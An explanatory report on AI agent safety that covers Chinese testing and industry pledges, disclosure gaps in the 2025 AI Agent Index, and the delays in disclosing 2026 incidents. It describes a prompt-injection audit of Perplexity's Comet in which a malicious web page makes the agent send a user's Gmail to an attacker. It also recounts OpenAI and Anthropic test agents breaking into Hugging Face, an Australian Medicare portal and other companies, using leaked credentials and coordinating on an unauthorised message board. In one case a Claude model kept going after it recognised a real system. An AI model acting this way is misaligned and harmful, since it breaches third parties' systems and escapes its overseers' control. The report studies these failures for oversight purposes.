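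The platform's results are broken down by named model family, unlike most of CAICT's. Risk indices were consistently low for the GPT and Claude families, while those for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in at least some areas. In May 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving but that loss-of-control safety had stagnated. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's August update reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

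When Concordia AI presented its July report, it warned that agents were bringing AI into the software of banks, hospitals and factories. The platform's results could help these organisations choose a model, but they don't show how an agent built on that model behaves.

At least two research groups in China have also published safety tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Lab, examined how safely OpenClaw behaved on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It also studied whether agents become less safe as they add to their own memory and tools, a problem that a test of a newly installed agent would miss. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) divides AI safety into 94 risk dimensions.

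Government bodies have begun further projects. CNCERT announced an AI cybersecurity testing initiative on 18 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity*, 2026). Another institute under MIIT has recruited companies to build a separate benchmark. More testers may find more faults, but if each uses its own tasks and scoring, a developer can advertise whichever result is best.

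### What Chinese companies have promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the AIIA's voluntary AI Safety Commitments. According to the Carnegie Endowment, they promised to look for severe threats by attacking their own systems, to be open about what their most advanced models can do, and to set up teams responsible for safety.

Later promises dealt specifically with agents. Thirteen companies signed the AIIA's agent safety commitments in early February 2026, before the queues for OpenClaw formed. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports that 31 internet companies were the first to sign a pact in July on how agents collect, process and use personal data. On 4 November, CAICT and 19 other organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched the Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development.

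| Date | Promise | Signatories | Who is to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | AI Safety Commitments | 17 companies | CAICT, through company disclosures and tests |
| February 2026 | Agent safety commitments | 13 companies | Not stated in AI Safety in China |
| July 2026 | Pact on agents and personal data | 31 companies at first | Not stated in TechNode |
| November 2026 | Self-discipline convention | 20 organisations | Industry associations and the public |

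The signatories can't be added together, because companies such as Tencent and Alibaba signed more than one of these documents.

*Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) summarises the convention's eight measures. Four concern trust between agents, security, internal oversight and user protection. The other four mainly promote growth through shared infrastructure, compatibility between products, wider access to the technology and faster use of agents in manufacturing and commerce. A company could keep the promise to speed up deployment without testing the agents it sells.

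### Which promises anyone can check

The data pact would be among the easier promises to check, provided it limits what agents may collect. A tester could give a phone agent a simple task, such as booking a restaurant, record everything it sends from the phone and look for data that the booking didn't require. Testers could also check compatibility by connecting two companies' agents. The convention's promise to upgrade security is much vaguer, since almost any improvement would satisfy it. Only a person with access to a company's records could judge whether it has improved its internal oversight.

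A promise is easier to check if it names an action and a limit. For example, a customer can test the claim "Our agent asks for confirmation before every payment" in an afternoon. AI Safety in China reports how many companies signed the February commitments but not what they promised, so readers can't tell from it whether any of the promises are this specific.

CAICT is well placed to check whether companies keep their promises, because it tests agents and leads the convention. In July 2025 it launched an expanded framework for the 2024 commitments and planned to work with the signatories through disclosures and "test verification", according to *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Tests would be stronger evidence than disclosures, which are companies' own accounts of their work. But if CAICT keeps the companies anonymous, the public can't match a failed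 test to the company that made the promise.

Public oversight under the convention also depends on what companies publish. The research firm SemiAnalysis found a published safety result tied to a named model for only 3.6% of 857 releases by nine Chinese developers, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Outsiders can sometimes find problems without a company's help. In October 2026, a group of researchers called Swarmchasers reported misbehaving agents on Tencent's cloud, and two days later Tencent confirmed unexpected web browsing by third-party models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国AI代理被指首现“失控”行为 官方提守牢AI安全底线*. The agents had tried to get data from another company's map service. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice an agent paying the wrong invoice inside a company's own accounts.

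## What the developers of thirty leading agents disclose about safety

A company that buys an invoice agent can't see how the product behaves in other customers' accounts, so it depends largely on what the developer publishes. For the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of published safety information about each of thirty prominent agents and found nothing in more than half of the cases.

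### How the researchers chose and described the agents

The researchers started with 95 candidates. They searched with the research modes of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, then compared the results with existing lists of agents and consulted two experts on Chinese AI. To be included, a candidate had to meet criteria for agency, impact and practicality.

To meet the agency criterion, a product had to work with little supervision, plan towards a broad goal, change things in other systems and handle varied tasks. For example, it had to be able to make at least three tool calls reliably on its own. The impact criterion required either strong public interest, such as 10,000 online searches, or an important developer. The developer had to be worth at least $1 billion or belong to a recognised group, such as the signatories of the AIIA's 2024 safety commitments. To meet the practicality criterion,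 the product had to be usable by the public for general tasks without software engineering skills.

These criteria leave out agents that companies build for their own use and products limited to one field, such as law. An agent sold only for processing invoices would not qualify, but Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which a company could use to build such an agent, does qualify. For platforms like this, the researchers described the most capable agent that a customer could readily build.

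The Index has 45 fields for each agent, on subjects such as its developer, tools, approval rules and safety tests, for a total of 1,350 entries. It relies on public documents and emails from the companies, not on its own tests of the agents. It therefore measures how much developers disclose, and an agent with a full set of entries could still be more dangerous than one with almost none.

On 12 December 2025 the researchers sent the draft entries to the companies, which had until 11 January 2026 to correct them. Only 23% replied, and four of the thirty sent substantive comments. The Index describes the agents as of 31 December 2025, though the researchers still accept corrections. The revised paper counts 227 entries with no information, up from 198 in an earlier version, so older accounts of the Index may give different totals.

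### More than half of the safety entries are empty

The eight safety fields cover:

- built-in protections against harmful actions
- sandboxing
- the kinds of risk the developer evaluated
- the results of its own safety tests
- tests by outsiders
- scores on capability benchmarks
- programmes for reporting flaws
- known incidents

The thirty agents have 240 entries in total, of which 135 are empty. The share of empty entries is highest for enterprise agents, which companies use to automate business tasks.

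| Type of agent | Number of agents | Empty safety entries | Share empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 | 66% |
| Browser, phone or computer | 5 | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 | 44% |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 | 56% |

An empty entry for known incidents may mean that there was no incident to report, rather than that the developer failed to disclose one. The researchers found incidents or security concerns for eight agents, so this field accounts for at most 22 of the empty entries. Excluding it, at least 113 of the remaining 210 entries, or 54%, are empty.

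Chat agents do better partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make seven of the twelve, and these companies test their models for catastrophic risks and publish the results. Developers of enterprise platforms mostly report on data security, yet many enterprise agents, once a customer has set them up, start work unprompted whenever an email arrives or a database changes. According to the AI Agent Index website, thirteen of the thirty agents had the highest levels of autonomy, and the developers of only four of those disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent's actions.

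Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was the only product with information in all eight fields. Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi OK Computer each had information in only one. But a completed entry can be weak evidence. Claude Code's entries on internal and outside safety tests refer to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models it can run on. That card has a section on the misuse of agents and includes results from attacks on the model's use of tools, but it does not necessarily show how well Claude Code's own permission settings work.

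Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop twenty of the thirty agents. They found none for four agents that can work autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx Orchestrate and n8n.

For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of telling other people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Six agents identify themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser does. A supplier who receives a wrong order from an agent that doesn't disclose it is an AI might blame a careless employee, and the agent's developer might never hear of the error.

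### System cards and outside tests

Only four of the thirty agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* explains that these documents cover an agent's autonomy, behaviour and risks in real use. A useful card for the invoice agent would state how often the agent followed hidden instructions when it could make payments, and whether it stopped for approval.

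The card for ChatGPT Agent covers topics including false statements, cyberattacks, autonomy and attempts to get around its safeguards. Elsewhere, Staufer and colleagues count only two agent-specific cards, those for ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They don't explain why their counts differ, but it may depend on whether a section in a model's card counts as an agent-specific card.

Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of the thirty agents. The researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 agents and describe it as documented for three: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. The paper does not explain how it classified the other four. Claude Code is probably one of them, since its entry mentions an outside test of the model.

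Developers had published task performance scores for nine agents, but internal safety results for only five. Eighteen agents had programmes that let outsiders report security flaws, sometimes for a reward. These programmes can lead to repairs, but a buyer who knows only that one exists can't tell how many flaws people have found or how quickly the developer fixed them.

### Five agents are a small sample of China

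Companies incorporated in the United States make 21 of the thirty agents, those incorporated in China make five, and the other four come from elsewhere. The researchers found published safety frameworks, which describe how a company manages AI risks, for 15 of the thirty agents, including one of the five Chinese agents.

The sample has only five Chinese agents, so if one more of them had a framework, the share of Chinese agents with one would double from 20% to 40%. The conference version of the *2025 AI Agent Index* gives both figures, with 40% (two agents) in a chart and one in five in the text beside it.

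Chance could also produce a result as low as one in five. If half of all Chinese agents had a safety framework, the same share as among the thirty, a random sample of five would include no more than one with a framework about 19% of the time.

The contrast with American agents is sharper, as the chart shows frameworks for 16 of 21 (76%). If 76% of Chinese agents also had frameworks, a random sample of five would include at most one with a framework about 1% of the time, and at most two about 9% of the time. The strength of the comparison therefore depends heavily on how the researchers classified a single product. The five Chinese agents were also not a random sample. The selection favoured prominent products and large companies, so they may not resemble the many smaller agents on sale in China.

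Classification is difficult because the documents vary so much. The only Chinese framework in the text is Z.ai's, for which the AI Agent Index lists a statement of self-discipline principles for the company's developer platform and the platform's content-safety rules. Judging by their titles, these have a different purpose from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safeguards to the dangers of more capable models. A stricter count might have found no framework among the five Chinese entries. Across all 30 agents, the Index counts 15 with frameworks and 10 without any such documentation, which leaves five unexplained.

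The agents are grouped by where their developers are incorporated, so Manus, whose company is registered in the Cayman Islands, is among the four agents from elsewhere, even though Chinese authorities blocked its foreign takeover.

The researchers found documented compliance with security or other standards for one of the five Chinese agents and 25 of the thirty agents overall. Some of the standards they looked for are American, including SOC 2 and FedRAMP, which the US government uses for cloud services. A company that sells mainly in China has less reason to obtain either.

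Staufer and colleagues caution that Chinese companies may comply with standards without documenting it publicly. They searched documents in both Mandarin and English, and two native Chinese speakers reviewed the coverage, but no public search could have matched CAICT's anonymous test results to a particular phone agent.

### An unpublished test of Perplexity's Comet

Comet is a web browser from the American company Perplexity, with an agent that can sort an inbox or order groceries. The AI Agent Index's *Comet* page rates the agent's autonomy at the two highest of five levels. Users can stop the agent but have little chance to guide it while it works, and the researchers found no case in which it asked for approval. They also found no information for four of the eight safety fields, including outside testing.

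But Perplexity had hired an outside security company, Trail of Bits, to attack Comet before the product's launch on 9 July 2025. In the audit, which took place in April, the testers showed that a malicious web page could cause the agent to send a user's Gmail messages to an attacker. Trail of Bits made the work public in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) on 20 February 2026, ten months after the audit and seven weeks after the Index's cutoff.

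The Index entry was still correct, because "none found" refers only to public information. But the delay meant that a company choosing a browser in the autumn of 2025 could not have used the findings to decide whether to give the agent access to employees' email.

Perplexity's security lead said the audit helped the company close the gaps before launch. Trail of Bits does not report results from a repeat test, so outsiders can't check how well the fixes worked. In 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported a prompt-injection flaw in Comet, so the audit had not removed every weakness of this kind.

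### Who controls what Comet does

Several parties can affect the outcome of an attack on Comet. The language model's maker affects how readily the model follows instructions hidden in a web page, although the Index could not establish which model Comet used. Perplexity decides how the browser separates a page's text from the user's request. The customer chooses the task and which accounts to leave logged in.

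Comet also affects the owners of the websites it visits, who may have no agreement with Perplexity and may not know that an agent is visiting. Comet's requests appear to come from the user's own internet connection. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

Unclear records can be a serious problem for customers. *Perplexity Comet*, an assessment by a United Nations University computing centre, notes that the Comet agent uses the logins already open in the browser, and warns that auditors will attribute the agent's actions to the person who owns those accounts. If a bookkeeper asked Comet to summarise a supplier's web page and the agent sent a confidential price list to an attacker, the email log might list only the bookkeeper as the sender. The assessment also says that an employer without an enterprise agreement has no contractual protection for the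 data Comet processes.

### HubSpot's agents are a joint product

HubSpot, an American company that sells software for managing customer relationships, has a product called Breeze that lets businesses build their own agents by filling in templates, without writing code. HubSpot's software automatically selects an OpenAI model to run each agent, and HubSpot adds a protective layer called PurpleLlama.

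The table shows how control is divided for the two products.

| Party | Comet | Breeze |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Trains the model, which the Index does not identify | OpenAI trains the model |
| Agent builder | Perplexity connects the model to the browser and adds defences against hidden instructions | HubSpot provides the templates, tools, permission system and protective layer |
| Customer | Chooses the tasks and which accounts to leave logged in | Writes the instructions, sets the triggers and decides which actions need approval |

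HubSpot requires approval for actions by default, but an agent that starts automatically can run in the background without approval. Suppose a small company makes an agent that updates a client's contact details whenever an email asks for a change, and the company turns off approval to save time. A fraudster then emails a false phone number, and the agent enters it. An employee later calls the number to confirm a large order and reaches the fraudster.

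In this case, OpenAI might have tested the model against deceptive messages, and HubSpot might have tested the template with approval switched on, but neither would have tested the agent that this company ran. The company knew its own settings but had no access to OpenAI's or HubSpot's unpublished tests. Staufer and colleagues conclude that neither the platform nor the business customer can fully control or see what the other contributes. They argue that companies should share more information and risk along this chain.

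Breeze agents work mainly inside a company's own databases and tools, which limits the harm they can do to outsiders. Other platforms give customers more freedom. Nine of the thirteen enterprise products let the customer choose the model, so a customer could replace it after the builder has finished testing the agent.

Almost all of the thirty agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so better tests of those models would help many products. But OpenAI cannot test every combination of instructions and permissions that HubSpot's customers might choose, so those customers would still need to test their own agents before giving them important work.

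### What a security certificate checks

Perplexity and HubSpot list SOC 2 among the standards they meet. In a SOC 2 audit, an independent accountant examines how a service company protects its systems and its customers' data. The auditor might check who can open customer files, who must approve changes to the software and whether the company keeps logs. A Type I report covers the design of these controls on a particular date, and a Type II report covers whether they worked over a period.

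The auditor can do all of this without giving the agent a task. Suppose the invoice agent's vendor has a good SOC 2 report, which confirms that only authorised people and software can reach the payment system. The agent is authorised software, so even if it follows hidden text in a forged invoice and pays a fraudster, every control in the report may have worked.

Staufer and colleagues record general compliance audits, such as SOC 2, separately from outside tests of the agent itself. Most of the thirty agents have documented compliance standards, but developers have published internal safety results for only five. A buyer who accepted SOC 2 as proof of safe behaviour would approve many agents whose developers have published no evidence of how the agents behave.

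SOC 2 still helps with other risks. A company that controls access well is less likely to let a former employee read customers' invoices or to expose its payment keys to thieves. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is more relevant to agent safety, but certification covers an organisation's management process and doesn't measure how often its agent makes a wrong payment.

In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a system. The test can also examine an agent's behaviour if the testers try to mislead the agent, as Trail of Bits did with Comet. HubSpot disclosed penetration testing by PacketLabs but did not publish the method or results, so buyers can't tell whether the testers tried to deceive a Breeze agent or only attacked the software around it.

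HubSpot's *Breeze Agents*, a page on the company's trust site, lists three frameworks under "security controls". One is the AI risk-management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The other two, a checklist and a list of common risks, are from OWASP, a software-security non-profit. The frameworks can help HubSpot decide what to test, but listing them doesn't give buyers any test results.

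The software review site G2 tested one of HubSpot's ready-made agents, which answers customers' questions. G2's *HubSpot Breeze Customer Agent* reports that the agent passed an average of 18.5 out of 50 customer-service tasks over four runs. A language model separately scored its responses at 83% for accuracy and 69% for compliance with policy.

These scores need some caution because G2 wrote the tasks itself and counted missing results as failures. An agent that fails to answer a question also hasn't necessarily done anything dangerous, and the product differs from the custom agents in the Index. Still, unlike a SOC 2 report, the 69% score for policy compliance gives a company a specific reason to check the agent's answers about refunds or discounts before letting it talk to customers unsupervised.

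## Agent incidents of 2026 and how long disclosure took

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or training gained unauthorised access to the systems of an AI company, an Australian government agency and several other organisations. Google also confirmed an incident involving its Gemini model. The public learned of these incidents between five days and about four months later.

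### Hugging Face found the intruder before OpenAI did

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems behind it, gained administrator-level access to some of them and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in an environment it had meant to cut off from the internet. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face; they were looking for material that would help them complete the test.

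Hugging Face told law enforcement about the intrusion and published a notice on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data.

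On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to investigate suspicious activity on its systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. They contacted Hugging Face again, compared findings and concluded that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July. Unnamed people familiar with the investigation gave a similar account in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, saying that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had ended and the FBI had learned of it.

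OpenAI took nine days to notice, counting from 11 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier signs of trouble as missed or not acted on. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet when they weren't supposed to. The same day, agents used leaked user credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face, although OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July break-in. On 27 June, an alert led staff to a run of the same cybersecurity test, and those on call advised that it didn't need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline, then resumed cybersecurity tests two days later.

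OpenAI therefore had an alert about this test two weeks before the break-in. Its staff investigated, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how much it mattered that the agents were communicating with one another, so more alerts alone might not have helped.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it made this estimate already knowing what to look for. Its new procedure may matter more. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a serious alert.

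In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) checked part of OpenAI's account as outsiders. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days working at OpenAI's premises. According to Greenblatt, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised shared message board between 7 and 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the scope of the incident.

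The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they point out. Their report is therefore stronger evidence than a company's own account, but the investigation was short and depended on OpenAI for access. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. These would examine whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

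### Anthropic searched its old tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The earliest incidents dated from April.

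In all three cases, the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. This was untrue because Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. The model recognised that the system was real but continued.

In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it, including one at a security company whose credentials Claude then used. In the third case, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

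Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. This is plausible for the runs in which Claude treated the whole exercise as simulated, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after identifying a real system. Anthropic also has an interest in this reading, because a faulty test environment is easier to fix than a model's behaviour. It said it was discussing an outside review with METR.

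The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed an agent in their systems, and might never have learned of it without the review. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the test logs as they came in would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Google's incident occurred during a test of Gemini in May, and the company confirmed it around 19 September, 111 to 141 days later depending on the day of the test. These dates alone don't show whether Google knew about the incident for months or confirmed it soon after finding out.

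### The Medicare portal and an email to a public inbox

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

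The Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case, so its dates are easier to check than those of the other incidents. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the sequence in Australian time. The break-in took place early on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded it internally by 12 August, during the review of past tests and training that followed the Hugging Face incident. The team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at 2.42 am on 10 September.

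Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's dates, 18 June and 10 September, are 84 days apart. The first is a US date and the second an Australian one, so the gap is 83 days in a single time zone.

OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, and staff didn't see the email until the afternoon of 11 September. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and reported the incident the same day to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on The Guardian's reporting, adds that Services Australia didn't ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. Albanese made the case public on 24 September, Australian time.

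OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports another reason he gave, that staff had treated the matter as a technical one and looked for a technical contact.

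The flaw still existed when Services Australia checked for it in September, so someone with worse intentions could have used it during the four weeks OpenAI spent establishing the facts. Waiting was reasonable in one respect, since an early warning may be wrong and cause unnecessary alarm. But a short message in August with the portal's address and a description of the flaw would have let the agency start repairs, even if OpenAI didn't yet know why its agent had behaved as it did. Kwon accepted this at the hearing and said the company would now notify affected parties before it fully understood an incident. He said OpenAI had since told the state of New South Wales about another case within 48 hours.

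Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might not have discovered the break-in without the email. The government's systems had not detected it, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why.

### Time to notice and time to tell

The table splits the time between an incident and its disclosure into the time the developer took to notice the incident and the time it then took to disclose it. Anthropic gave only the month for its earliest incidents, so its figures are ranges.

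| Case | Start of the incident | Days until the developer noticed | Further days until it told those affected | Days from the incident to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July | 9 | 0 | 5 by Hugging Face, 10 by OpenAI |
| Anthropic, earliest case | April | 85 to 114 | 3 | 91 to 120 |
| Google's Gemini | May | Unclear | Unclear | About 111 to 141 |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 19 June, Australian time | At most 54 | At least 29 | 97 |

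The organisations affected by Anthropic's earliest case and by the Medicare case learned of them after about the same delay. Anthropic noticed its case very late but then told the organisations within three days, while OpenAI noticed the Medicare break-in sooner but then waited about a month to tell those affected.

This difference matters for any duty to report failures. If a law had required developers to tell those affected within three days of discovering an incident, OpenAI would have had to contact Services Australia by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. The law would not have shortened Anthropic's delay, because the company met that deadline. Only better monitoring or an earlier review would have done so. A deadline that runs from discovery could discourage a company from searching its old records, unless the law also required such searches.

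Hugging Face is the only affected organisation in these cases known to have detected the agents by itself. Its notice and OpenAI's announcement five days later prompted both developers to search their past tests, which led to the other discoveries. If Hugging Face had not noticed the agents, OpenAI's alert of 19 July might still have uncovered the break-in, but the searches that found the Medicare case and Anthropic's three incidents might have started later or not at all.

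The figures for Hugging Face also depend on which event counts as the start of the incident. The table starts from 11 July, when the agents broke into the company's production systems. OpenAI's agents had created files on Hugging Face with other people's credentials in May, and OpenAI reported this 92 days later.

None of these delays shows how quickly developers would report an incident under a strict legal deadline. In Australia, companies still decided for themselves in November whether to disclose incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome mandatory reporting.

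On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare case, including a duty to report harms caused by AI within a set time. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the government had not said how long companies would have to report, and that those reporting on time would get some protection from penalties. The protection could encourage companies to report harms, provided it doesn't also cover those that ignored earlier warnings. The article adds that Australian police had not opened an investigation into the Medicare case because nobody had formally reported a crime.

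### Failures in developers' tests and in customers' use

All of the cases in the table occurred while developers were testing or training models, not while customers were using them. They are good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic did not adequately contain and monitor their own agents, but they do little to show that businesses are adopting agents too quickly.

The agents also had fewer safeguards than those on sale. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for its cybersecurity test to measure what the models could do, and Anthropic had left out the filters and monitoring that accompany its released models. Both companies say their usual safeguards would have detected or blocked the behaviour. If so, a customer's agent would be less likely to do the same thing. Outsiders would need to repeat the tasks with those safeguards on to confirm the companies' claim.

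These incidents also show that adoption surveys miss some of those at risk. Agents harmed Services Australia and the companies that downloaded Claude's software package, whether or not they used agents themselves. A country where few firms use agents could still be harmed by tests that a developer runs in another country.

Failures that occur while customers are using agents are more directly relevant to adoption. Examples include Summer Yue's deleted emails, the client reports that QClaw erased in Shanghai, and the large bills that some OpenClaw users received. In these cases the agents were doing ordinary work for their owners, with access the owners had given them.

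Such failures should become more common as more people use agents, even if the agents don't get worse. Suppose 1,000 companies use invoice agents one year and 10 report a wrong payment, and the next year 6,000 use them and 30 report one. Reported failures have tripled, but the share of companies reporting one has fallen from 1% to 0.5%. To learn whether agents are becoming safer, investigators would need to know how many companies used them and how many reported failures each year. They would also need to know that companies were equally likely to report a failure in both years.

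The public record of customers' agent failures is too sparse to give a rate of incidents per agent. Dataiku's survey of chief information officers comes closest, but it counted officers who had seen an agent act against company policy or intentions rather than incidents.

It is also harder to measure how long customers' failures go unnoticed. Yue saw the deletions as they happened, but a company whose invoice agent pays the wrong supplier might not notice until the right supplier complains weeks later. OpenAI and Anthropic could search the logs of their tests for old incidents, which a small company can't do if it hasn't kept its agent's logs.

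The October incident on Tencent's cloud is hard to place in either group because it is still unclear whether a developer was testing the agents or a customer was using them.

### What incident databases can count

Incident databases collect cases like these so that people can look for patterns. Many of their entries depend on news reports, so they mostly contain failures that journalists heard about and considered worth covering. Journalists will readily cover a break-in at a national health service by a famous company's agent, but they usually won't cover a duplicate payment at a small manufacturer, even if it happens at hundreds of manufacturers.

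*Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, is dated 1 September, but Anthropic had published its account a month earlier and the first of the incidents took place in April. Counting entries by month could therefore place an April incident in September. The entry also combines break-ins at three organisations, so the number of entries doesn't show how many organisations were harmed.

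The Medicare case is hard to count for a similar reason. HeadTopics describes access to three government websites, Bot Mutiny refers to four government systems, and Information Age reports that OpenAI's agents accessed data on at least five federal and state sites. Later discoveries probably explain some of the difference. A database could reasonably record one incident with several targets or a separate incident for each target.

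News coverage also arrives late. A count made at the end of August would have missed the June incident at the Medicare portal, and a researcher might have concluded that June was quiet. Because delays can last for months, a recent fall in incidents may only mean that companies haven't disclosed the latest ones yet.

The number of undisclosed cases could be large. Information Age reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about cybersecurity incidents in which its agents took unintended actions. A database that relies on news can't usefully record each one unless OpenAI or the organisations publish the details. The total may also grow. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

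Incident databases are still useful for learning what can go wrong. A tester who reads just one entry about Anthropic's incidents would know to check whether a supposedly isolated environment has internet access. But nobody can use a database to calculate how often agents fail, or to rank countries by safety, without knowing how many agents are in use and what share of failures becomes public.

### Reports from Chinese developers

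It is unclear whether any Chinese developer has published a dated account of its own agents' failures comparable to OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The nearest example so far is Tencent's statement in October. It responded to an outside report and concerned other companies' models, so it gives little idea of what Tencent would disclose unprompted about its own agents.

Chinese developers' public silence about such incidents has several possible explanations. They may have had fewer incidents, run fewer tests of the kind that went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic, or given their agents less freedom. They may also have reported incidents privately, since China's emergency-response guide advises AI providers to notify regulators of significant ones. Or they may not have searched their records.

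A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety. By 20 July, Claude had already broken into other organisations' systems, but Anthropic had published nothing about it, and the two affected organisations it later reached had no complaints. The lack of reports would also have been misleading about OpenAI's access to the Medicare portal.

A published report of a search that found no incidents would be better evidence. At the Australian hearing, Anthropic said it had checked hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no break-ins at Australian government websites. This is the company's own claim, but Anthropic said what it looked for and roughly how much it examined, so an auditor with access to the records could check it. Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai could publish a similar statement about their own tests.

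## Duties to audit and report in the United States and the European Union

Suppose a hotel group operating in California, New York, Illinois and France uses an agent to merge duplicate guest profiles, and the agent deletes 40,000 profiles that were not duplicates. A small software company built the agent on a model from one of the largest AI developers. Nobody is hurt, but staff spend weeks reconstructing bookings. As of December 2026, no AI law in the United States or the European Union clearly requires any of the three companies to report the deletion, or to have tested the agent for this kind of mistake. The EU's general data-protection law probably requires the hotel group to report it.

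### Three state laws for the largest developers

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, but some of SB 315's main duties start a year later. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an article from the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models in these states and across the country.

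All three laws apply to frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that train such models and had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York and Illinois use the same limits.

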